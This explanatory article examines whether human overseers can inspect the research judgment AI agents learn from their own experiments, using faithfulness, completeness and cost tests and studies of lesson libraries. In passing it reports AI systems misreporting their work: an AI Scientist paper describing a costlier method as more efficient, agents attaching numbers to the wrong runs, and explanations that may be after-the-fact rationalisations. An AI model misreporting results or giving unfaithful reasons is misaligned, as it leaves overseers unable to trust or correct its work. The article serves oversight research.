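# How legible to human overseers is research judgment that AI agents learn from their own experiments?

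## Research judgment and the places an AI agent can keep it

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets experiments over many steps. It is usually a language model with tools to search the literature, write code and start computing jobs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent if it selects its own next action in at least one stage of research, which excludes a model that a person prompts at every step. The idea is older than language models. The Robot Scientist of 2004 automated the full cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in yeast genomics, and it logged its hypotheses in a machine-readable form that people could audit afterwards.

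Today's AI agents work on more open-ended problems, and they increasingly decide what to try next based on experiments they ran themselves. To learn why an agent took one direction and dropped another, its overseers, the people responsible for checking, correcting or stopping it, have to look wherever the agent keeps what it has learned. Some of those places are much easier to inspect than others.

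### One cycle of research

An agent works in a cycle. It proposes an experiment, such as a change to how a small model trains, then writes the code, launches the job and collects the numbers. It judges whether the change helped, by how much, and whether chance could account for the difference. It then chooses the next experiment, and can draw on everything it found in earlier rounds. Autoresearch, a 2026 program by Andrej Karpathy, is a very simple version of this cycle. As *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes it, the agent changes the code, trains briefly and keeps the change only if the score improves.

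Research judgment, also called research taste, is the ability to choose which question, method or experiment to pursue before its outcome is known. It differs from the ability to carry out an experiment, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two by giving them to different agents. The Researcher agent decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, but never writes or runs experiment code. A separate coding agent implements each proposal and reports back. The Researcher has 40 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, and its main challenge is using that time well.

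*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that an agent can propose far more candidates than it has the computing time to run, so progress depends mainly on which directions it pursues. These choices are hard to grade. A test suite can score a piece of code in minutes, but a choice of direction is scored late and only in part, since usually nobody runs the experiments that the agent passed over. The score that an agent is trying to raise is also not enough to guide its choices. According to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, a loop with no outside source of direction tends to end up making small refinements to its current best configuration.

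### Weights, prompt and external memory

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights are the numbers inside it that training adjusts, and they determine how it responds. The prompt is the text the model receives when it produces a response, including instructions, the task, and whatever else the surrounding system adds. The model itself retains nothing between prompts. External memory makes up for this by storing text outside the model, and the system copies some of the stored entries into the next prompt.

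Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, sort the contents of such stores by how much they have been processed. The least processed are records that preserve each run almost as it happened, followed by critiques and corrections of single runs, and then by general rules that a model has drawn from many similar runs. The least and most processed kinds matter most for a research agent. An experiment log is the detailed record of what the agent ran, with what settings and results. A lesson library stores lessons, which are short general statements that the agent writes from past runs and retrieves to guide later ones.

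So judgment that an agent has learned can sit in its weights, in written lessons or in experiment logs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, put all three into one line:

y = π_θ([x; raw experience; condensed experience])

Here x is the new task, for instance "choose the next experiment". Raw experience means the retrieved traces of earlier runs, with their observations, actions, intermediate states and rewards. Condensed experience means the retrieved summaries, such as rules of thumb or causal lessons. The square brackets and semicolons mean that the system joins these texts into one prompt. The agent's policy π, with weights θ, turns that prompt into the output y, in this case the experiment the agent picks.

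Zhao and colleagues define raw experience as traces of successful runs, while condensed experience comes from both successes and failures. In a system that follows this scheme, information about a failed experiment can reach the next prompt only if a lesson includes it.

Zhao and colleagues study agents whose weights never change. All the learning is stored as text, which a person can open and read. Developers can instead train the model on the results, which replaces its weights θ with new weights θ′. The choice will then reflect the earlier runs even if both experience slots are empty.

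### Judgment from human text and from the agent's own results

An agent has expectations about what tends to work before it runs its first experiment. They come from training on papers, textbooks, code and discussion that people wrote, and people had already filtered much of this material. Reviewers rejected papers, editors asked for missing controls, and developers chose which data to include. This filtering has faults, such as leaving out most failed experiments, but outsiders can examine much of it.

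Self-generated experience is the record of an agent's own experiments and their outcomes. It bears directly on the problem at hand and can include every failure. But it can influence the agent's next choice before any person has looked at it.

Systems in use combine the sources in different proportions. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on the agent's own past experiments. Its method retrieves the relevant ones, judges whether they are enough to decide if a direction deserves more investment, and gathers new evidence only when they are not. The agent in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* keeps structured records of findings, failed explanations and open hypotheses, but it sends every decision about direction to a store of one human researcher's taste. Both agents also have leanings in their weights from human text,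 which makes it harder to say where any particular choice came from.

### Forty runs and a choice

An invented example illustrates the problem an overseer faces. An agent is trying to raise the accuracy of a small image classifier on a fixed computing budget, and it has finished 40 runs using two families of methods. In 28 runs it tried family A, new schedules for the learning rate (how much training adjusts the model at each step). Three of these brought small gains and 25 failed. In the other 12 it tried family B, ways of filtering mislabelled images out of the training data, and five of these brought clear gains. The agent picks family B for run 41.

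However, nine of the 25 failed runs in family A ran out of memory and crashed before producing a score, so they provide almost no evidence about learning-rate schedules. Without them, A succeeded in three of 19 runs and B in five of 12. B still looks more promising, though by a smaller margin.

Suppose first that the reason is stored in a written lesson: "Learning-rate schedules rarely help on this task; prefer data filtering." The agent's prompt contains the task and this lesson, but no logs. An overseer can read the reason in a few seconds. But the lesson leaves out the nine crashes, and its presence in the prompt does not prove that it influenced the choice. The agent might have picked B anyway because its training text favoured data filtering.

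Now suppose the agent wrote no lesson and the reason is only in the logs, which the system copies into the prompt. The logs contain all the evidence, including crashes, but no statement of how the agent weighed it. An overseer can read 40 records and decide which family should get the next run, but the agent may have judged differently.

In the last version, a developer has trained the model on the 40 runs, rewarding choices that led to gains, and then deleted the logs. The prompt contains only the task, and the agent picks B. If the overseer asks for a reason, the model will give one. It may be the right one, but the overseer has no document to check it against.

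In each case the agent chooses B, and the overseer wants to know why. A useful answer would include which runs influenced the agent, whether the crashes counted against A, and whether the agent would have chosen B without any runs. The agent's judgment is legible to the extent that the overseer can get such an answer from something readable, faithful to what drove the choice, complete enough, and easy enough to check.

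### How far agents choose directions today

As far as public evidence shows, people still choose which research programmes to pursue. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, found no evidence that any of four frontier labs relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. METR's risk assessment, published in May 2026, covered agents inside those labs in February and March.

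The labs have handed over much more work since then. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported Anthropic's September figure that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development work, but leading a piece of work falls short of deciding which work the company should do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, states that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents into six phases, starting with "Decide", and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced. Decisions take few words, so the volume of text probably understates the agents' part in them. By November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen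 (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, but that figure mostly measures how well agents carry out work.

In some projects that a person has defined, agents already make most of the choices. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but humans chose the problem and the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

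Anthropic also tested single decisions. Its staff took 129 moments from real research sessions where the human researcher had taken a detour, gave various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the human's was better. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 won 64%. On a separate set of 127 moments where the human's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Because the win rate depends so much on which moments are selected, the trend over time is better evidence than the level on either set.

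Kanke's study, run in October 2026, tests whether an agent can tell which of its own ideas are worth running. Six frontier models each received seven papers on language processing, all made public in the previous ten weeks or so, which left little follow-up work to copy. Each model worked on each paper twice, once alone and once as a team of two proposers, a critic and a lead, and proposed five small experiments each time. For every experiment, the agent registered a hypothesis and a pass mark, usually a threshold that a statistic had to exceed. It then estimated the probability of a pass and ranked the five experiments by how much they merited pursuing.

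Every experiment then ran, including the ones ranked last. A separate model implemented each one on a single machine within 45 minutes, the evaluation ran again on a fresh machine, and three AI auditors judged the outcome. The agents had no history of their own runs, so the study measures the judgment they bring from training and reading.

They proposed 415 experiments. AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those went beyond the source paper in a way few researchers would have thought of. Of the experiments that ran, about two thirds built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction.

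The agents were weaker at choosing among their ideas than at coming up with them. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, against 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well. The difference was 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15), so the data are compatible with no advantage from ranking. Agents tended to write down their most obvious idea first, and they ranked their ideas largely in the order they had written them.

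Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192. A forecaster who always gave the pass rate from the other papers would have scored 0.240, so the agents had some predictive skill. A fresh copy of the same model, which read only the source paper and the five registrations, scored within 0.006 of the agent that had searched the literature and designed the experiments, a difference well within the margin of error.

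AI models supplied every label behind these results, with no human baseline, although the auditors did catch eight of the ten defects Kanke had planted and raised no false alarms on the ten originals. Each setup ran only once. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run whatever their rankings, and an agent whose ranking controls the budget might think harder about it.

The fresh copy's result looks encouraging for overseers, since the written registration seems to have conveyed about as much of the agent's expectation as the agent itself could use. This may be partly because each registration had to be complete enough for a different model to implement. The fresh copy also shared the agent's weights. Agents' rankings agreed more with those of judges from the same provider than with those of judges from other providers, which suggests that some of the preference comes from training.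 A human reading the same registration could not draw on that training.

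## What makes learned judgment legible

To find out why the agent in the 40-run example chose data filtering, an overseer needs text that meets four conditions. It must be readable, meaning that a person understands it. It must be faithful, meaning that its content influenced the choice, so that different content would have led to a different choice. It must be complete, including everything important behind the choice. And it must be possible to check with far less effort than redoing the work would take. An agent's learned judgment is legible to the degree that the text explaining it meets all four conditions.

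*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines legibility more narrowly, as the capacity to represent an agent's decision-making in terms that operators, users and affected outsiders can understand. This definition mostly covers readability, because an account can be clear to all of these people without having influenced what the agent did.

### A test for each condition

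Readability is the easiest to test. Someone from the same field who did not follow the run reads the text and says what it recommends in a new case. "Prefer data filtering on this task" passes, but "cfg7 beats cfg3 unless wd is high" fails for anyone who doesn't know the agent's abbreviations. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, automated a similar test for chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. A second model grades each text from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). To check the grader, they damaged good texts, for example by encoding them or swapping in nonsense words, and the grades fell to half the maximum or less. Undamaged reasoning from five models scored between 97% and 99.9% of the maximum. These models wrote readable prose by default, but the questions were exam problems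 and puzzles, which are far shorter than a research run.

Testing whether a lesson is faithful, meaning that it actually drives the agent's choices, requires an experiment. The overseer edits the lesson to recommend learning-rate schedules instead of data filtering, keeps the rest of the prompt the same, and has the agent choose again. Each version needs many trials because a model's output varies between attempts. If the agent picks data filtering in 18 of 20 trials with the original lesson and 17 of 20 with the edited one, the lesson had almost no influence, and the preference probably came from the weights. If the second count is instead 3 of 20, the lesson drives the choice. A third version that mentions data filtering without recommending it would show whether the recommendation matters or just the mention.

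Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose the same kind of test for AI-produced results. Their auditor changes one hypothesis, constant or data item at a time and reruns the check. If the check still passes after a change that should matter, the result did not depend on that item. Emmons and colleagues use "faithful" in a stronger sense, for text that reflects the model's true internal process. They hold that this can't be measured directly, because nobody can yet fully interpret the model's internal computation as reasoning. Editing a lesson tests only whether the text affects the agent's choice, which can be observed. Zhao and colleagues found that agents do not always pass this test.

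To measure completeness, Emmons and colleagues ask whether a person with the user's expertise could follow the reasoning to the same answer without adding any non-trivial step. They call this measure coverage, and the same five models scored between 95% and 99% on it. A research choice has no answer key, but an evaluator can adapt the test by giving a qualified person only the record and asking what to run next. Agreement with the agent isn't quite enough, because someone who reads only the lesson from the 40-run example will also pick data filtering and never learn about the crashes. The reader should then see the logs and report whether anything in them changes their assessment.

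Such tests need care for two reasons. First, a copy of the agent's own model is a poor substitute for a human reader because it can fill gaps that would stop a person, as the fresh copy in Kanke's study may have done. Second, high coverage scores on exam problems are weak evidence about whether an agent writes down its real reasons for choosing a research direction. Emmons and colleagues graded only hard problems that the models had solved, arguing that a hard problem forces a model to write out its reasoning, whereas the text on an easy one may be a rationalisation. Choosing between two families of experiments may take a model very little reasoning, even when the choice is important.

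The cost condition has a formal version. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, call a research agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify that its claims are correct with

E_verify ≪ E_generate

that is, with much less effort than it took to produce them. The reviewers may use only the agent's outputs, the sources it cites and a provenance graph, a machine-readable network that connects each claim to the reasoning steps and sources behind it. A system fails if reviewers have to rerun experiments or piece the reasoning together from logs. For measurement, they propose the average number of minutes that an expert needs per claim.

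Rasheed and colleagues' main example is The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that writes whole papers. In one project, it was asked to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network while keeping accuracy. Its new training schedule raised accuracy but used 23% more computing operations and 18% more time, and the paper still presented this as improved efficiency. Independent evaluators found the contradiction only by reading code and logs for hours, which Rasheed and colleagues compare to the effort of doing the original research by hand.

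The definition does not specify how much smaller the effort has to be. It also concerns whether a claim is correct, so applying it to the reasons for a choice extends it. The comparison shifts as agents improve, because when an agent can produce a result in a few minutes of computing, even a quick human check can take more effort than producing it. The total checking time is then what matters to an overseer. If an agent makes 200 choices a day, a person with one free hour a day has 18 seconds to check each.

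A check can also be easy to run because it tests the wrong thing. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values from the agents' own files, attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. A program that only looks for the number somewhere in the files accepts nearly all of them. For a lesson such as "filtering adds 1.2 points", the useful check traces the figure to the run it supposedly came from. A figure that fails this check may still be right, because most of the claims that the study's stricter checker could not certify were traceable.

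Improving an agent on one condition can help or harm it on another. For example, a one-line lesson is easy to check because it leaves so much out. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), however, readability and faithfulness rose together. Training for faithful reasoning produced the most readable text, and training only for correct answers produced the least readable, though the differences were a few points on a 100-point scale.

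### Correct, reproducible, interpretable, fluent

A legible reason can be a bad one. The rubric of Emmons and colleagues gives full marks for readability to confused reasoning, as long as a person can follow it. This is useful to an overseer, who can see that the agent counted crashes as failures and tell it not to. Conversely, Eigner and colleagues describe proofs that the proof-checking program Lean accepts, and that establish the stated theorem, but by a different argument from the one the author gave. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but an overseer who asks why an agent chose a direction needs to know the argument.

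Anyone with the saved code can reproduce run 41's accuracy without knowing why the agent preferred that run to the alternatives. Rasheed and colleagues make this point about existing provenance standards, which document what a system ran and with what data so that others can repeat the workflow. Rerunning the agent may not reveal its reasons either, since it can choose differently the next time. The Singapore Consensus similarly distinguishes auditability, which lets people reconstruct an agent's actions, from legibility, which lets people understand them.

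*The Legibility Problem* (Carter, 2026) distinguishes mechanistic interpretability, the effort to understand what happens inside neural networks, from the worry that people will not understand the discoveries AI systems produce, however well they can see inside the systems. A similar distinction applies to learned judgment. If an agent demonstrably acts on a written lesson, people can learn a good deal about its choice without examining the network. An accurate map of the network's internal features would fail the cost condition if a specialist needed weeks to decode it.

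If an agent explains a choice only when someone asks about it later, the explanation cannot have influenced the choice. It may still be accurate, but its fluency is no evidence of that. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites work showing that AI-generated explanations may not match the underlying process, and that long ones can hinder understanding. A decision record is a note of the options, the reasons and the expected result, written at the time of the choice. It is more likely to be faithful because the agent can act on it. But an agent can also settle on an option first and write the reasons second, all before the experiment starts, so a decision record needs the editing test as much as a lesson does.

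### Four hard cases

Chess engines are right far more often than any human player, and their best moves can baffle grandmasters. Carter quotes a description of their play as "too far past the human frontier" to understand fully. A person can read the move and the line of play that the engine expects to follow, but has no reason for the move that they could check without searching a vast number of positions. Players trust this largely illegible judgment because it wins, so legibility is only one basis for trust. But a chess game produces an undisputed result within hours, which few research directions do.

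A complete log of a million lines records every action in readable text, but reading it at one second a line would take about 278 hours, or seven working weeks. Searching helps if the overseer already knows what to look for, such as "out of memory". Having another model summarise the log is faster, but the summary needs checking too. The log also lacks the agent's interpretation of its results, as Rasheed and colleagues point out. The Singapore Consensus likewise calls for developers to build interfaces that explain an agent's planning instead of listing its actions in opaque logs.

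An agent may record a true lesson that it never uses, such as "Batches above 512 images run out of memory on this machine." An overseer can read it in seconds and confirm it from the logs, but if the agent would make the same choices without it, the lesson explains none of them. A library of such lessons could pass a careful accuracy review even though the agent chose its experiments on other grounds, and correcting an entry would not change what the agent does.

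A false lesson that the agent always follows is more legible than a true one it ignores. If the agent writes "Learning-rate schedules never work on this task" and obeys it in every trial, the overseer knows why schedules have vanished from the plan, and can check the log and find three runs in which schedules did bring gains. If nobody checks, the error may persist, because the agent runs no more schedules and so gathers no new evidence against the lesson.

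*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) retells a medical case with a similar trap. An early 20th-century physician often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, and confirmed the hunch by feeling their tongues. The physician did this without washing hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. The physician's notes would have shown an excellent record, and a reader would have had to know about the unwashed hands to see the problem.

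### Human experts cannot fully explain themselves either

A senior scientist who calls an idea unpromising may be unable to explain why beyond having a feeling about it. If we trust such people, it seems unfair to demand more from an agent. The classic statement of this problem comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) observes that people can ride a bicycle without being able to tell how they keep their balance. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) extends the idea to science: no rules can account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry. The ability to find such ideas is very close to what research judgment means here.

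Psychologists have also found that people give confident but wrong accounts of their own choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many such experiments. In one, participants wrote essays against their own opinion, moved towards the essay's position, and then gave their new opinion when asked what they had thought a week earlier. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using general theories of what usually causes what, and are right when the true cause happens to be plausible. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) disputes this, arguing that the review is selective and that the data could reflect participants responding to what they thought the experimenters expected. The objection about agents can still hold, because it needs only the weaker claim that people's explanations are often unreliable.

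Kahneman and Klein supply the rest of the objection. On their view, you can decide whether to trust an expert without hearing any reasons. Klein had spent his career studying successful intuition, for example in fire commanders, and Kahneman had spent his documenting errors, yet they agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the environment contains stable cues to what will happen and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players, test pilots and livestock judges meet these conditions, while people who pick stocks or forecast distant political events do not. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is sound. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under specifiable conditions.

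The same standard can be applied to agents, and they may meet it in some areas. An agent that tunes small models gets a clear score within the hour, and can make more such choices in a week than a scientist makes in a year. Choices between whole research programmes are more like long-range political forecasts, with feedback that is late, sparse and ambiguous. Skill at tuning does not guarantee skill at choosing programmes. Kahneman and Klein call this kind of uneven skill fractionated expertise and consider it the rule among professionals, who, like those observing them, find it hard to tell where the skill ends. Anthropic's test of next steps, where the models did well on one set of moments and badly on the other, is at least consistent with this pattern. An agent's record can also go out of date when its developer retrains the model, because the retrained model is in effect a different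 agent.

Colleagues can often make do with a partial explanation from a human expert because they share the expert's training. Kahneman and Klein note that weaker grandmasters could not find some of Bobby Fischer's or Garry Kasparov's moves, but could recognise that the moves were right when someone led them through the reasoning. A research agent has read the same textbooks as its overseer, so partial explanations can help the overseer to some extent too. They help least with judgment the agent drew from its own experiments, which the overseer has not seen. If Nisbett and Wilson are right that people often explain their own behaviour with whatever reasons their culture makes plausible, there is a further difficulty. A model that has learned from human text can produce a plausible reason of this kind for almost anything, and that reason will mislead most when the agent has learned something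 unusual.

Tacit judgment is also easier to put into words than the objection suggests. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot dangerous infections before blood tests did, but could not at first explain how. Researchers went through specific past incidents with them and identified a set of cues. Some of the cues were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the cues, and the researchers turned them into a training programme. This took considerable work, which hospitals had good reason to support.

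Accountability gives people another reason to accept an expert's unexplained judgment. A scientist who spends a year of a laboratory's budget on a hunch has to answer for it, and Kahneman and Klein suggest that direct consequences for error help experts appreciate the limits of their skill. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) argues that no one can hold an agent accountable in this way. Responsibility falls to a person who did not make the choice and who needs the reasons for it more than the scientist did. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises the related concern that AI tools used early in research obscure judgments people could once attribute to individual researchers.

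The last difference is scale and speed. One scientist's blind spot mostly affects one laboratory, while thousands of copies of a model may share the same blind spot. Eigner and colleagues warn that agreement between AI systems is no evidence that they understood a claim, because two systems that misread it the same way will agree. The volume of AI-generated work also makes ordinary review impractical. Eigner and colleagues report that in October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once, with machine-checked versions of about 42% of the main results. *Symposium* (2026), which proposes a shared record of AI scientist agents' work, points out that scientists can build on each other's findings because peer-reviewed publishing leaves a public body of work, and that agents' speed makes their output even harder to review. People also watch less closely once a machine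 is in charge, an effect known as automation bias.

Some of the things that let people trust an unexplained human hunch are therefore weaker or absent for agents, though this doesn't make an agent's judgment worse than a scientist's. The case for demanding reasons is weaker when an agent has a long and relevant record, as chess engines do.

### What working scientists want to check

Ai2, a research institute that builds AI models and tools for science, interviewed 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026). It asked where they would welcome help from agents, what could go wrong and what safeguards they would need. The scientists came from a network Ai2 had built through earlier surveys. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), all 17 work in the United States,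 and Ai2 described the study as exploratory, not as a survey of scientific opinion.

Ai2 sorted scientists' concerns into validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Several scientists already check AI answers against the original publications because they worry about subtle errors and about tools that retrieve only the studies favouring a preferred hypothesis. They may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for, and which information it used. A reader cannot tell from a polished report which sources the agent left out.

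Most of these checks concern how an agent did a task that a person had set. The scientists drew the line on delegation in different places. A biologist chose not to get research ideas from AI, whereas an anthropologist thought it could usefully take over the routine write-up of methods and results. Ai2 called for records of agents' actions and suggested tests, such as whether a literature review misses contradictory evidence. It has yet to develop those tests with scientists.

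*From Overload to Insights* (2026) studied scientists who used an agent to analyse complex data. They were willing to rely on it when it cited its sources, explained what it was doing and left them room to intervene. They could easily check whether the cited material supported a recommendation, and the agent's plans helped them review its reasoning before its code affected their results. However, their willingness to rely on the agent doesn't show that its plans were faithful to its actual reasoning. Establishing that would require changing a plan and observing what the agent did next.

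## Written lessons and how far they match the evidence

A library of written lessons is the easiest place for an overseer to read what an agent has learned, but how reliable a lesson is depends on how the agent arrived at it. In most systems, a program or a model judges whether a run succeeded, a model writes a lesson from the run, and the system stores it. When a similar task comes up, the system retrieves the lesson and copies it into the agent's prompt.

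### From a finished run to a line in the prompt

Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) is an early, simple way for agents to learn from written lessons. When the agent fails a task, it writes a critique of its attempt, which the system adds to the prompt for the next one (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, *Honest Lying*, 2026). The model's weights stay the same. Reflexion solved 91% of a set of programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without reflections.

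ExpeL, also from 2023, turns past runs into general rules that apply across tasks. According to *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), ExpeL keeps a single list of rules, and a model goes through the whole list after each successful run to add, edit or remove rules. ReasoningBank, from 2025, writes up to three entries per run, each with a title, a sentence on when to use it and a few sentences of advice. It has separate writing instructions for successful and failed runs.

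Research agents now apply these steps to whole projects. *EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which one agent proposes ideas, another writes and runs the experiments, and a third turns their histories into lessons. One memory stores research directions, and another stores methods for processing data and training models. For each new project, the system adds to its prompts only the two entries about directions and the one about methods that are closest in meaning to the project's goal or proposal. After the system had learned from earlier experiments, the share of its code that ran successfully rose from 34% to 45%.

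How this system judges outcomes could mislead an overseer. If the engineering agent cannot get any code to run within its allotted attempts, the system records the research direction as a failure. A model compares the results with a baseline only if the experiments run. A bug can therefore cause an idea to be recorded in memory as unsuccessful, much as the nine crashes counted against learning-rate schedules in the 40-run example.

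Wei and colleagues require more from each entry. Their system pairs every lesson with the record it came from, and the lesson has to state when it applies, what the experiment found, and what this implies for future spending. They also tested how much the written lessons contribute. Across 25 machine-learning topics, the full system scored 0.674 out of 1, compared with 0.649 with only the records and 0.506 with no accumulated experience. Most of the benefit seems to come from having past results available in some form. The library started empty for each topic, so the experiment doesn't show whether lessons from one project help or mislead in another.

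*Épi* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of the same name that stores lessons along with "dead ends", approaches it gave up on and why. Both can point to the relevant code and results. At the end of each session the agent writes a handover note for the next one, and a different model regularly reviews whether the evidence supports the agent's view of its progress. Over a few days, with its weights fixed, Épi set 120 records on mathematical problems, such as tighter bounds and denser packings. Huang and colleagues want researchers to be able to trace how a method developed, but their results consist of mathematical records and coding scores, which don't measure whether anyone can.

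For the agent in the 40-run example, an entry in the format of Wei and colleagues might look like this:

| Part of the entry | As the agent wrote it | After an overseer's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Small image classifier, fixed computing budget | Unchanged |
| Finding | Schedules helped in 3 of 28 runs, filtering in 5 of 12 | Schedules helped in 3 of the 19 runs that finished, filtering in 5 of 12. Nine schedule runs ran out of memory |
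| Implication | Stop testing schedules and prefer filtering | Prefer filtering for now, and rerun the nine crashed schedules with smaller batches |
| Source | Runs 1 to 40 | Runs 1 to 40, with the crashes marked |

An overseer can read this entry in under a minute and check its counts against the logs. Searching the rest of the library for "out of memory" might turn up other lessons based on crashed runs. Comparing versions of the entry would show when "rarely help" became "never work". The overseer can then correct or delete the entry, although the agent may write the same lesson again if the uncorrected logs remain.

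*Confucius Code Agent* (2025) describes notes kept in ordinary text files, with tools to search, read, edit and delete them. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent with similar files and argues that they will stay valuable as models become able to read longer prompts, because people can inspect and edit them.

An overseer can compare versions of a memory only if the system keeps the old ones. The memory that Lee and colleagues built never changes or deletes a lesson, so an overseer can always see which lessons the agent had, but contradictory lessons pile up. ExpeL's list stays tidier, but a rule that the model removes is lost unless someone has saved a copy. The agent in *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) can rewrite how its memory works in the middle of a project. It keeps a history of these revisions and can reverse them, but an overseer would have to follow changes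 to how the memory works as well as to its entries.

### How one unlucky run becomes a rule

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result was luck. An agent that writes lessons from single outcomes may share this tendency, called outcome bias. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether a lesson from a chance outcome changes what an agent does next.

Nakayashiki generated 256 synthetic worlds. In each, an agent has a routine job, such as exporting sales records, and can use either of two tools that cost the same and differ only in reliability. A log records each tool's results over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded in 80–93% of its runs and the worse one in 50–70%. The gap is always wide enough that the better tool would still be the better choice after one more failure.

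Each world had four scripted versions of a previous run, in which an agent used either the better or the worse tool and either succeeded or hit a temporary error. Eleven models each wrote lessons from these runs, using slightly modified ReasoningBank instructions. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run after seeing the full log, the result of the previous run and one memory item. Depending on the trial, the item was the lesson from that run, a lesson from the same run with the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or a bare instruction to use the worse tool. Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before collecting the 90,084 answers.

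The table gives the share of answers that picked the worse tool. Its last two rows are for lessons the models wrote under changed instructions.

| Memory item | After a chance failure of the better tool | After a lucky success of the worse tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson from that outcome | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Lesson from the opposite outcome | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Bare instruction to use the worse tool | 17.6% | 12.0% |
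| Lesson, writer told to judge the decision and not the outcome | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| Lesson, same instructions after success and failure | 3.1% | 0.1% |

After a chance failure of the better tool, agents with the matching lesson chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% for agents with an irrelevant fact. All the agents could see the log, so the lesson added no evidence about the tools.

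The main measure also allows for the effect of the reported failure itself. After a reported success, agents chose the worse tool in 0.1% of cases with either the lesson or the irrelevant fact, so the calculation in percentage points is

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2

with a 95% confidence interval from 9.7 to 12.6. The lesson had its effect only together with bad news. When agents read the same failure lesson after a reported success, they picked the worse tool in just 0.2% of cases.

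Lucky successes of the worse tool did almost no damage. Nakayashiki suggests, but did not test, that ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the difference. After a failure, they tell the model to work out why the run failed and write down recovery procedures, which presupposes that the agent did something wrong.

Some switches to the worse tool were not clear mistakes. The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the worlds where the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events, and 18.1 points in the half without that statement. Without it, an agent could reasonably suspect that a tool that had just failed was still broken, so 4.2 points is the better estimate of plain error.

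The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a lesson about the better one failing. Qwen 3.8 Max did so in 39.1% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 27.7%. Six of the 11 models met Nakayashiki's criteria for letting chance results influence the next decision, and two others showed smaller effects. So an overseer can't assume that a lesson system that works with one model will work with another.

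Reading the lessons would not necessarily have shown a reviewer how the agent would misuse them. In one world, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other in the same run. That is sensible advice for the middle of a run, but in the next session the agent took it as a reason to start with the other tool, which had succeeded in 196 of 365 runs, compared with 309 for the tool that had just failed.

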